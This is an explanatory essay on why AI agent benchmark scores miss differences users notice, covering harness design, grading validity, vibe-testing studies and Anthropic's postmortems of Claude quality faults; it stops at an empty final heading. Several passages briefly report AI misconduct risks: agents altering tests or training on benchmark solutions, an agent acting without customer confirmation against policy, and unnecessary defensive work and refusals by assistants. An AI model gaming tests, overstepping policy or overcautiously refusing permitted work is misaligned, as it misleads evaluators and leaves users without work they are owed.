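# Why benchmark scores miss differences that users notice in AI agents and assistants

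## How a benchmark score for an AI agent is produced

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools, such as a web search or a command line, and take several steps towards a goal. People who build or buy agents compare them largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with its own test of success, and the usual score is the percentage of tasks that an agent completes. Two agents can have nearly the same score but seem clearly different to people who use them to shop, plan a trip or fix code. Sometimes users prefer the agent with the lower score. Most causes of this mismatch between scores and users' experience can be traced to a specific step between a person's request and the published score.

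### From a request to a result

*EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday digital errands, gives the example of a request to find a bag under $75 that suits a full day's hiking. The software around the model, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), places this request after a system prompt of standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then generates text. If the text has the form of a tool call, such as a search for daypacks, the harness runs the search, adds the results to all the preceding text and calls the model again. The model might next open a shop's product page, then return to the search because the bag costs $82.

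This loop can repeat many times. The model keeps no memory between steps and works only from the text that the harness returns, a point central to the argument of *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The harness also determines what happens when a page fails to load, how to shorten an overlong history, and when to stop. The person finally gets a product name, a price, a link and perhaps some reasons. They have used a system, meaning one model in one harness with particular settings, and they cannot tell which part of it produced the result.

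A user who asks an agent to find a bag can easily judge the result. They click the link, look at the straps, and either buy the bag or ask for a smaller one. But nobody else can compare that user's judgment with a judgment of another agent.

### Turning the request into a task

To produce a comparable score, an evaluator must first settle what the shopper's wording left open, such as whether $75 includes delivery, and to which country, and whether "suits" means a certain volume or a hip belt. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, showed that an agent could write the requested script and still fail because the tests looked for it at a file path that the instructions never mentioned.

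The evaluator must also choose between the live web and a frozen copy. On the live web, prices change and products sell out. Huang and colleagues regraded the same finished outputs after 30 days, and the mean score fell from 68.98% to 61.42%. A frozen environment removes that drift. *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents, uses fixed datasets so that other people can reproduce its results. But a frozen environment doesn't test whether an agent notices changes, such as a product that sold out that morning.

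The harness involves many choices, even though the result is reported as a single percentage. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes how that research organisation runs a benchmark of 500 software repairs. In the prompt, Epoch AI tells the model how many tokens (short chunks of text) it may use and warns it not to alter the tests. The model gets three tools, one for running commands and two for editing files. It works in a container without network access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's later history from the container so that the model cannot look up the human fix. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines.

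Next, a program, a language model or a person must decide whether the agent did the task. A program is fast, cheap and consistent, but it may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A language model used as a grader, called an LLM judge, handles free-form work better, but its verdicts vary and evaluators have to check them against people's. Expert human graders supply the standard for that check and cost too much to use often. In the bag example, a program can compare the price with $75. A person, or an LLM judge with a rubric (a written list of criteria with levels), has to decide whether the bag suits a day in the hills.

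Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, the evaluator also decides how many attempts each task gets, and then takes an average. If an agent makes nᵢ attempts at task i and passes cᵢ of them, its score over N tasks is

score = (1/N) × (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c_N/n_N)

An agent scores 50% if it finds a good bag in three out of four attempts and books the right train in one out of four. An agent that always finds the bag and never books the train also scores 50%.

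### Three designs

The bag request is hard to grade because many bags would satisfy it. Benchmark designers have mostly avoided this problem by choosing tasks where a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

One way to produce a score is to ask only questions with a single short answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 such questions for general assistants. In a typical one, the agent has to find a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients on the website of the US National Institutes of Health and report how many people had enrolled. The correct answer is 90. A program compares the agent's final answer with the stored one and accepts only a near-exact match. To check that each question had one answer, two more people answered it independently. About 68% of the questions needed no changes, and the team corrected or removed the rest. Human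 respondents got 92% right, against 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. Agents have since closed that gap, with an entry of 3 June 2026 on the *GAIA Leaderboard* scoring 93.36%. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* now ranks agents on a successor with ambiguous requests, changing environments and time limits.

Evaluators can also check software by running it. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from twelve popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue report and the code from before the fix, and it must produce a change. The grader applies that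 change and runs both the tests that failed before the original fix and others that already passed, all of which must pass.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe one such task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The human fix touched five lines, and annotators thought an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes. The task is in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked and that became the standard version of the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Models had trained on the solutions, and OpenAI found that many of the remaining unsolved tasks had tests that rejected working code. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

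A customer service agent must talk to somebody, so neither a short answer nor a test suite fits well. *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model to play the customer. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Mei prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both figures. The agent is given the policy and the shop's tools but not Mei's instructions, so it must find out what she wants through conversation.

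When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state, in which only the bottle is being returned. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the task's result is their product, so the agent must pass both. The wording of the conversation does not otherwise affect the result. τ²-bench has replaced τ-bench and, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), adds a telecom domain where the customer can also use tools, as people do when a support line talks them through a repair.

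### What standardisation buys, and what it gives up

Evaluators fix these conditions mainly to compare models. When several models face the same tasks with the same tools, a difference in score is easier to attribute to the models, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses a single harness for this reason. Fixed conditions also let other people repeat a result, and they save money, mostly on grading. Mialon and colleagues estimate that one GAIA question took two hours of annotators' time to create and validate. A program can then grade any number of answers to it at almost no cost. Running the agents still costs money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) records $1,686 for an evaluation of Claude Opus 4 on 165 GAIA questions in one harness. Paying experts to read every answer would add to that cost.

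Evaluators give up some realism to make answers easier to grade, and this shows in how they word questions. One GAIA question, about astronauts, requires a last name, then a semicolon, then a number of minutes with commas as thousands separators. Hardly anyone talks to an assistant like that. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that real users ask under-specified questions, and that a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or keeping the most trustworthy one. They left such behaviour out because it is hard to grade factually. GAIA also does not grade how an agent reached its answer, and it never requires an agent to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting.

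Zhang and colleagues accept a common harness as a legitimate way to compare models, but they point out that any standard harness contains design choices that interact with the properties of particular models. Scores from a common harness also don't show how much a developer could have gained by building a better one.

With τ-bench the sacrifice lies in the grader. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may not be sufficient for success. An agent might send back Mei's bottle without asking her to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy and leaves the database exactly as it should be. The opposite error happens too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the designers had foreseen. The grader marked it as a failure. (An airline might well have sided with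 the grader.)

### Validity and reliability

The concepts of reliability and validity, from measurement theory, help sort out these problems. Reliability is whether repeating the test under the same conditions would give the same score, and validity is whether the score supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

Suppose an agent is asked to find a hiking bag, and the grader passes any answer that names a bag priced under $75. The grading is perfectly reliable, because it produces the same score every time an evaluator repeats it on the same saved answers and web pages. But an agent that recommends a $20 evening clutch would also pass, so the score doesn't show that an agent is good at finding hiking bags.

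*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) documents a real case of the same kind. The benchmark's stored reference answers described the tasks but left out the solutions. One, for example, read "Weather analysis for Mumbai" and gave no temperature. Three people graded 100 attempts against these references and agreed unanimously on 91. Gurram then recomputed what the tools should have returned, which allowed 85 of the attempts to be checked. Despite the graders' high agreement, the new verdict differed from their majority verdict in 18 of those 85. The recomputed results supported the new verdict in 16 of the 18 cases and the graders' verdict in none, and the other two were ambiguous.

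The grading method can greatly change a score. On the same 306 attempts at these tasks, a simple word-matching rule gave the model Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4%, while Gurram's check of the tool calls and the reported values gave it 5.6%. Both methods use fixed rules, so repeating the grading would have produced the same scores and would not have exposed the problem.

Grading can be consistent even when an agent's performance varies between runs. When Huang and colleagues had their LLM judge grade one set of outputs five times, the totals stayed between 85.52% and 86.26%. Results vary more when agents repeat tasks on the live web. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) observes that GAIA agents retrieve live results and chain many steps together, so the same agent can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. If a second run could reverse a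 one-point lead, the lead doesn't show which agent is better, even if the tasks were well chosen.

The validity of a benchmark score depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Brand and Denain consider a very high score on SWE-bench Verified strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on its own. They do not think this evidence extends to software engineering as a whole, where task descriptions are vaguer and most code is private.

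### Three readings of one score

A researcher comparing two models treats the score as a property of the model. To support such comparisons, SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard that runs every language model in the same minimal harness, while its main leaderboard accepts any kind of system. Even the ranking on the separate leaderboard could change under a different harness.

A company about to release an agent to customers reads the score as a property of the deployed system. Zhang and colleagues think this is the only well-defined reading of those they discuss, because the model and harness produce the score together. But this reading holds only for the combination of model and harness that the evaluator ran. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 and retested key models, their performance on SWE-bench Verified improved significantly, although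 the models had not changed.

Someone choosing an assistant reads the score as a forecast of how useful it will be to them. For the forecast to hold, they must receive much the same system that the evaluator tested, bring tasks that resemble the benchmark's, and care about what the grader checked. The score can overstate or understate the assistant's usefulness, even when the buyer designs the test. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's own tests used one-shot coding problems, which missed the model's gains on longer and more complex work.

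## What users judge when they compare assistants

Someone who tries two assistants before choosing one usually types a few requests of their own and forms an opinion from the answers. That opinion can differ from the benchmark scores. Perceived quality is how good users judge a system to be from using it, whether or not they are right.

### Correctness, satisfaction and usefulness

Users can be pleased with an answer that doesn't meet the requirements of the task. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed people who build products on language models, including one working on a voice interface for cars. During trials, the system would do something only roughly related to the request. The engineers called this a bug, but the person testing it was delighted and thought it had done what they wanted.

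Users can also be dissatisfied with work that is correct. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a paper on unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, developers rate only runs that completed the task. The lowest rating is for code that would be hard to maintain, a run that took far too long, or output that needs extensive corrections. A grader that checks only for completion would pass all of these runs.

Satisfaction is a person's overall contentment with a product, and it depends on much besides the answers. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked users of chat assistants what frustrated them most, and 15 of 170 replies were about usage limits. Someone can think an assistant's answers excellent and still resent being cut off after ten messages. Expectations matter too. In the same survey, the 100 people whose first assistant was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 out of 5 for satisfaction, and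 the 39 who had come to it from another assistant gave it 2.82. (Part of that gap may be selection, since people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left.)

Measured usefulness is an assistant's measured effect on someone's work, such as a change in how long a task takes. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could, either without help or with one of seven models. Programmers who accepted more suggestions, or copied more code from the chat, tended to call the assistant more helpful. But these signs of preference were not associated with better performance on the tasks.

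Users can also prefer a tool despite recognising its drawbacks. Participants in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found a coding agent more helpful than a chatbot and preferred it, although they knew that they understood less when using it.

### How people run their own tests

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people form these opinions through the vibe test, an informal comparison in which users try their own prompts and judge the answers by their own criteria. They first surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. Nearly all had a technical background, about half of them as AI experts, and 92% used AI tools daily.

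Of the 44 people who answered the question, 38 (86%) had at some point found a model significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. This figure doesn't show how often that happens, since a single surprise in several years counts as a yes. Respondents also rated how closely their impressions matched published results on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 4.3, and nobody chose either end of the scale. These respondents seem to regard benchmark scores as a partial guide.

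Asked how they judge answers, 92% of the users surveyed named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own workflow. So a benchmark that measures correctness measures what these users care about most. When asked what benchmarks fail to capture, 61% chose workflow fit, 41% style or tone, 34% the handling of ambiguous requests and 32% consistency.

Nearly three quarters of those who described their methods tried tasks from their own work, and about two thirds compared models' answers. About 45% gave deliberately vague instructions to see what the model would do, and 39% ran the same prompt again to check whether the answer stayed consistent. About half improvised their prompts each time, which makes a vibe test hard to reproduce, even for the person who ran it.

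The team then collected 40 public comparisons: 20 YouTube videos, 10 Reddit threads, and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each named a model, described at least one concrete test, and gave a subjective verdict. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract the individual tests, then checked and corrected the results. Because they searched for words such as "feels" and "vibes" and selected for variety, the collection shows the range of things people judge but not how common each one is.

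From these sources Itzhak and colleagues derived two lists. The first covers what people vary in their prompts:

- the type of task and its complexity
- how much real-world context the prompt gives
- the role or audience it specifies
- how much it leaves unsaid
- how tightly it constrains the answer
- whether it comes with material such as code or a document

The second list covers how people judge the output. It includes correctness, clarity, tone, workflow fit, cognitive load (how tiring an answer is to follow) and friction (how hard the model is to steer). The other entries are how the model handles ambiguity, how reliable it is across reruns, how trustworthy it is, how human the exchange feels, and how the user set up the comparison.

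One shopper making the earlier request for a hiking bag under $75 might not mention their bad back, then judge an assistant by whether it asks about fit. Another might paste in links to three bags and want a one-line verdict. These shoppers could rank the same two assistants in opposite orders without either being wrong about the bags.

### Rewriting a benchmark for a particular user

To test whether such differences can change a ranking, Itzhak and colleagues built an automated version of the vibe test. A language model first turns a short description of a user into a profile of how that user writes prompts and how much they value each quality of an answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. A model then rewrites each benchmark prompt as that user might have written it, without changing the task.

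Two models answer the rewritten prompt. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, that answer wins. Otherwise, LLM judges compare the two answers on each quality from the user's point of view, and the profile's weights determine which one wins. The judges see every pair twice, in both orders, because an answer's position can influence them.

The team used 100 problems each from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two sets of short Python exercises, and wrote four user profiles. One is a beginner, an undergraduate who wants clear, well-explained code. Another is an advanced developer who wants efficient solutions and little commentary. One original prompt is a one-sentence request for a function that checks whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit position. The beginner's version is four long sentences, with requests for an explanation before each block of code, an answer that can go cell by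 cell into a notebook, a recap, and some small experiments to try afterwards.

The table compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model also from OpenAI, on MBPP+. Each figure is the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won. Ties were rare.

| User profile | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
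| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original prompts, the judges almost always preferred the smaller model for the beginner and GPT-5.1 for the advanced developer. Correctness had little to do with these preferences. When the researchers counted a tie wherever both models had solved the problem, about 94% of the results were ties, so the two models were close to equal by the benchmark's own measure.

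The models' default styles may explain these preferences. GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, and GPT-OSS-20B a longer, tutor-like one. A beginner who sends only the benchmark prompt gets a terse answer from GPT-5.1 and prefers GPT-OSS-20B's. When the prompt also asks for explanations, GPT-5.1 provides them and wins 77% of the comparisons. For the advanced developer, GPT-5.1's lead shrinks, probably because GPT-OSS-20B also becomes more concise when told to. So benchmark prompts partly test a model's default style, which matters less to users who say what they want.

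The neutral paraphrases serve as a control because they change the wording without adding information about the user, for instance by adding "Perform the following task:". For this pair of models they moved the win rate by at most three points, so rewording alone does not explain the reversal. The actual cause is less clear, because the personalised prompts change length, context, constraints and requested style all at once. Adding only one to three words, such as "simple", raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner to just 16%.

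The size of the effect also depends on the models. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o rose from 9% to 94%, but Qwen3-32B's win rate against the smaller Qwen3-14B stayed at 54%.

The beginner's reversal is not robust either. When Qwen3-32B wrote the personalised prompts instead of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 4% to only 40%, compared with 77% originally. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-5.1 no longer served as a judge, which can only be part of the explanation. The 77% was an average over three judges, so even if GPT-5.1 had voted for itself every time, the other two must have averaged at least 65%. The choice of model to write the prompts evidently matters too, and GPT-5.1 may write prompts that happen to suit it.

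In the study's small human check, six graduate students compared 32 pairs of answers. The researchers included only pairs on which at least two LLM judges agreed. The students agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. On the eight pairs from personalised prompts, they agreed with the judges only 50% of the time and with each other 40% of the time. Some said they had skimmed the longer answers. None of the pairs came from GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, so the human check doesn't confirm the 77% figure.

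All the tasks were short coding exercises with one prompt and one answer. An agent that uses tools and works for an hour gives its user more to judge, such as how long it takes and how often it stops to ask a question. The experiment makes it plausible that equal scores can hide strong preferences, but it doesn't show how often this happens among people using agents.

### Satisfaction with rival products

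Awan and colleagues surveyed people about the products they use. They collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through technology forums, and based their comparisons on the 237 collected in the second of two waves. Mean satisfaction out of 5 was 3.80 for Claude, 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, 3.51 for Gemini, 3.50 for Grok, 3.32 for Mistral and 2.95 for Llama.

The authors conclude that the leading products satisfy their users about equally despite differences in benchmark performance. The data support this only weakly, because with 45 ratings for Claude and 40 for DeepSeek, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of a third of a point. They also point out that a five-point scale compresses differences among people who are mostly content. They did not correlate satisfaction with benchmark scores but propose doing so in future work.

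Users' more detailed answers suggest differences that the averages hide. Users rated Claude higher than ChatGPT for technical tasks (4.00 to 3.65) but lower for help with communication (3.37 to 3.78). They also chose products for different reasons. ChatGPT users rated its interface as the most important factor, while Claude users rated its suitability for their work highest, closely followed by answer quality. DeepSeek users mostly chose it because of word of mouth, and Grok users cared most about its content policy. A benchmark that scores an assistant's answers cannot measure most of these factors.

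More than 80% of respondents used at least two assistants, so many could compare products directly. Their most common frustration was invented facts and citations (38 of 170 replies), followed by refusals and content filters (26) and the loss of earlier instructions or context (17). Benchmarks can test for invented facts, but lost context is harder to catch with a single short question.

### How product teams judge

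Companies that build products on these models have more at stake than individual users and more opportunity to test. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, whose products included a clinical speech system, legal document analysis and a creative writing assistant. Twelve practitioners described starting with vibe checks, 17 collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts in their product's field. Some consulted public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model. None ran a full public benchmark suite on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

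Some of these vibe checks were quite systematic. The designer of the writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, judged whether the answers sounded like a real person, and recorded scores out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Another participant noted what they liked and disliked in outputs and turned those reactions into written criteria for later evaluations. Van der Maden and colleagues consider such checks a necessary response to unpredictable models and think teams should make them more systematic instead of abandoning them. Their interviews show that practitioners value the checks, but interviews cannot establish that the checks pick better products.

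User impressions, like benchmark scores, can leave developers unsure what to fix. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees struggled to turn evaluation results into improvements. One team learned from a tester that its chatbot seemed patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. But the team couldn't tell from the complaint whether to change the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies.

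Experienced programmers look for some of the same things in agents as the survey respondents did. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), they emphasised correctness and readability, and one complained that most agents write messy, overlong code unless given enough instructions. Test suites check correctness but usually not readability.

### Whether scores predict preferences

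Several studies have found a close relation between benchmark scores and people's preferences, which suggests that benchmarks don't miss most of what people value. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) compared results on 160 benchmarks with the preferences of more than 2,000 paid annotators, who judged over 13,000 single questions and longer conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences. The exceptions were safety and adversarial prompts, where models with higher scores tended to do worse with annotators, and language assistance and open question answering, where there was no clear relation.

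However, the study covered only four models, all from the Llama 2 family and differing mainly in size (7 to 70 billion parameters). The largest model in a family usually beats the smallest at most things, so almost any two tests will rank them alike. People choosing an assistant today more often compare leading products that come from different companies and have similar scores.

Benchmark scores can correlate strongly with users' judgments overall and still often misorder assistants whose scores are close. Suppose that assistants' scores are spread evenly from 20% to 90%, and that perceived quality, on the same scale, equals the score plus a random error with a standard deviation of five points. Scores and perceived quality would then have a correlation of about 0.97, but users choosing between assistants that score 84% and 86% would prefer the lower scorer about 39% of the time.

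*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports that scores on Estonian exam questions (r = 0.86) and word definitions (r = 0.80) correlated closely with human ratings. Even so, the human raters preferred Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small open model, to GPT-4o, which surprised the researchers.

The way a benchmark is scored also affects how well its results match users' preferences, even when the questions stay the same. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares several ways of scoring multiple-choice tests with the votes of users on LLM Arena, a site where people choose between models' answers. Letting a model keep answering until it was correct often gave the ranking closest to the users' ranking. This method's advantage over a more conventional one was larger for technical questions than for creative writing.

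Matching the average user may still not help a particular one. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, took 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, an earlier name for the same kind of voting site, and compared each person's ranking of models with the overall ranking. They computed the rankings in two ways. Elo, a system from chess, adjusts two models' ratings after every vote. The Bradley-Terry method fits all votes at once, giving each model a strength β such that

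P(a user prefers model a to model b) = βₐ / (βₐ + β_b)

The correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

Gârbacea and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people's preferences differ, but some of the variation must be noise. A user could qualify with 25 votes. If these were spread evenly over the 20 models in the data, each model would appear in only two or three comparisons, and even people with identical tastes would produce quite different rankings. Two methods applied to the same votes also gave very different results, which is another reason for caution.

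Users' preferences don't directly measure how useful an assistant is, and studies that did measure usefulness had mixed results. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers with higher-scoring models worked faster, though the gains were not proportional to the differences in score. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found almost no gain from the higher-scoring model when a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro.

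Hua followed 297 of these users and compared them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). But this measure could hardly have detected a better model. About 93% of the group's changes were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample of changes, 95% had been merged by the developers who wrote them. A developer might have found the work much easier with Fable 5 but merged no more changes than they would have without it.

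### The argument in premises

People who say that benchmarks miss something users notice are usually making an argument with four premises:

1. Users report a difference between two systems.
2. The difference is real.
3. It belongs to the system they name.
4. The benchmark scores do not show it.

They conclude that the benchmark misses something of value. Each step is open to an objection.

Reports that users notice differences between assistants are subject to selection bias. People who notice a difference post about it or answer surveys, while those who notice nothing mostly stay silent, so even a large number of reports is weak evidence of how many users would agree.

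A user who tries five prompts may be seeing chance variation or being influenced by expectations, as with the two groups who rated ChatGPT differently. In controlled trials, users have misjudged how much an assistant helped them. However, some complaints about Claude did turn out to have technical causes that tests had missed.

The third premise is doubtful because users usually name a model, but they used that model in a harness. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that changing the harness or any other part of a coding agent can move its score by as much as a new generation of model. The user's own prompts can also matter, as they did for the beginner in the vibe-testing experiment.

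A critic of the fourth premise can reply that users have looked at the wrong score. An overall average may hide a difference that is clear in the results for particular tasks, or on a benchmark closer to the user's work.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion holds only if the difference also matters. Users may favour an answer for its friendly tone without getting more done, and a quality that one person values, such as a long explanation, may annoy another.

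## Faults in Claude that users reported and tests missed

Users can rarely prove that an assistant has got worse. But Anthropic later traced complaints about Claude in the late summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 to particular faults, and published when each one began and ended. Because the product is known to have changed, one can compare what users noticed with what the company's tests showed at the time.

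### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began reporting poorer answers in early August 2025. At first, the company could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had persisted and become more frequent, and found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

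The earliest bug began on 5 August and sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up those servers for an upcoming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once, and the misrouted requests got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across machines, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

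The other two bugs appeared in late August and affected how the system picks each token. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

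The remaining bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the chips, and an older workaround had been hiding it. Engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then appeared intermittently, depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on the small model Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

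### Why the average barely moved

If 0.8% of requests fail independently and a benchmark makes one request per task, a system that would otherwise pass 70% of tasks would pass about 69.4% (0.992 × 70%). That drop is too small to distinguish from chance in a test of a few hundred tasks.

People who work with an agent make many requests in one sitting, because every step of the agent's loop is a request. The chance that a session of n requests meets at least one failure is

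P = 1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

For 50 requests, the chance is 33%. A session of that length is fairly long but not extreme. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, cites production data in which coding sessions had a median of 15 model calls and a mean of 40.6. With 15 calls, the chance is 11%.

The failures in August 2025 tended to cluster in the same sessions because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. In a hypothetical 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each, 400 of the 50,000 requests fail. If the failures are independent, about 331 sessions have at least one, and most of those have only one. If the routing is perfectly sticky, the average failure rate is the same, but eight sessions fail on every request and the other 992 have no failures. When the eight affected users complain online,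 nearly everyone who replies will say that the assistant works fine for them. Anthropic did receive confusing and contradictory reports of this kind.

Real routing lay between these extremes. If each request had been misrouted independently, a user who sent 500 requests to Sonnet 4 at the August rate would have had a 98% chance of at least one misrouted request. The figure for Claude Code users was much lower, at 30%, which fits the idea that sticky routing concentrated the harm among fewer users. This comparison is rough, because some Claude Code users must have sent few requests or used other models.

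A benchmark whose tasks take 50 requests each should run into the fault as often as users do, if it runs on the same servers. Anthropic explains part of why tests missed it: Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An agent may write a broken line of code, see the error message at the next step, and fix it. The task still passes, but a person watching has seen the mistake and waited for the fix.

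Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its engineers had noticed complaints growing online but could not clearly connect them to particular changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, they did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also slowed them by limiting when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together the reports looked like random decline.

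### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code increased again in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the software around the model. None of these changes affected the API, through which other companies' programs call Claude directly, so benchmarking the same models through the API would not have revealed the faults.

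On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model reasons, and at high effort some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. So the tests showed a loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. A loss that is slight on average can also be serious on the hardest tasks, which may be the ones users complained about.

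Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the setting on the forum Hacker News as a sweet spot between intelligence, speed and cost. One user replied that they hadn't known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the original decision the wrong tradeoff.

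By then a worse problem had appeared. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper and quicker to resume a session after more than an hour away. The software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Anthropic thinks the bug also made some users reach their usage limits early, because each deletion stopped the system from reusing a stored copy of the conversation.

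This bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it, and the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic describes sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case, but how rare they are depends on the user. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a developer's comment on Anthropic's account, counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that more of Willison's prompting went into stale sessions than into recent ones. A benchmark run normally starts each task afresh and works through it without a break, so it could not have triggered this bug however many tasks it contained.

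Anthropic fixed the deletion bug on 10 April and introduced the next fault six days later, with the release of Claude Opus 4.7. The new model tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limits on 20 April.

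Anthropic does not name the evaluation that showed the 3% drop, give a margin of error or say how many other evaluations showed no change. Anyone who runs enough evaluations will eventually see one fall by 3% by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because both models dropped. If the drop is real, the earlier tests missed it because of the tasks they covered, and repeating them for another month would not have helped if none of those tasks suffered from shorter answers.

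### Right about the symptom, less reliable about the cause

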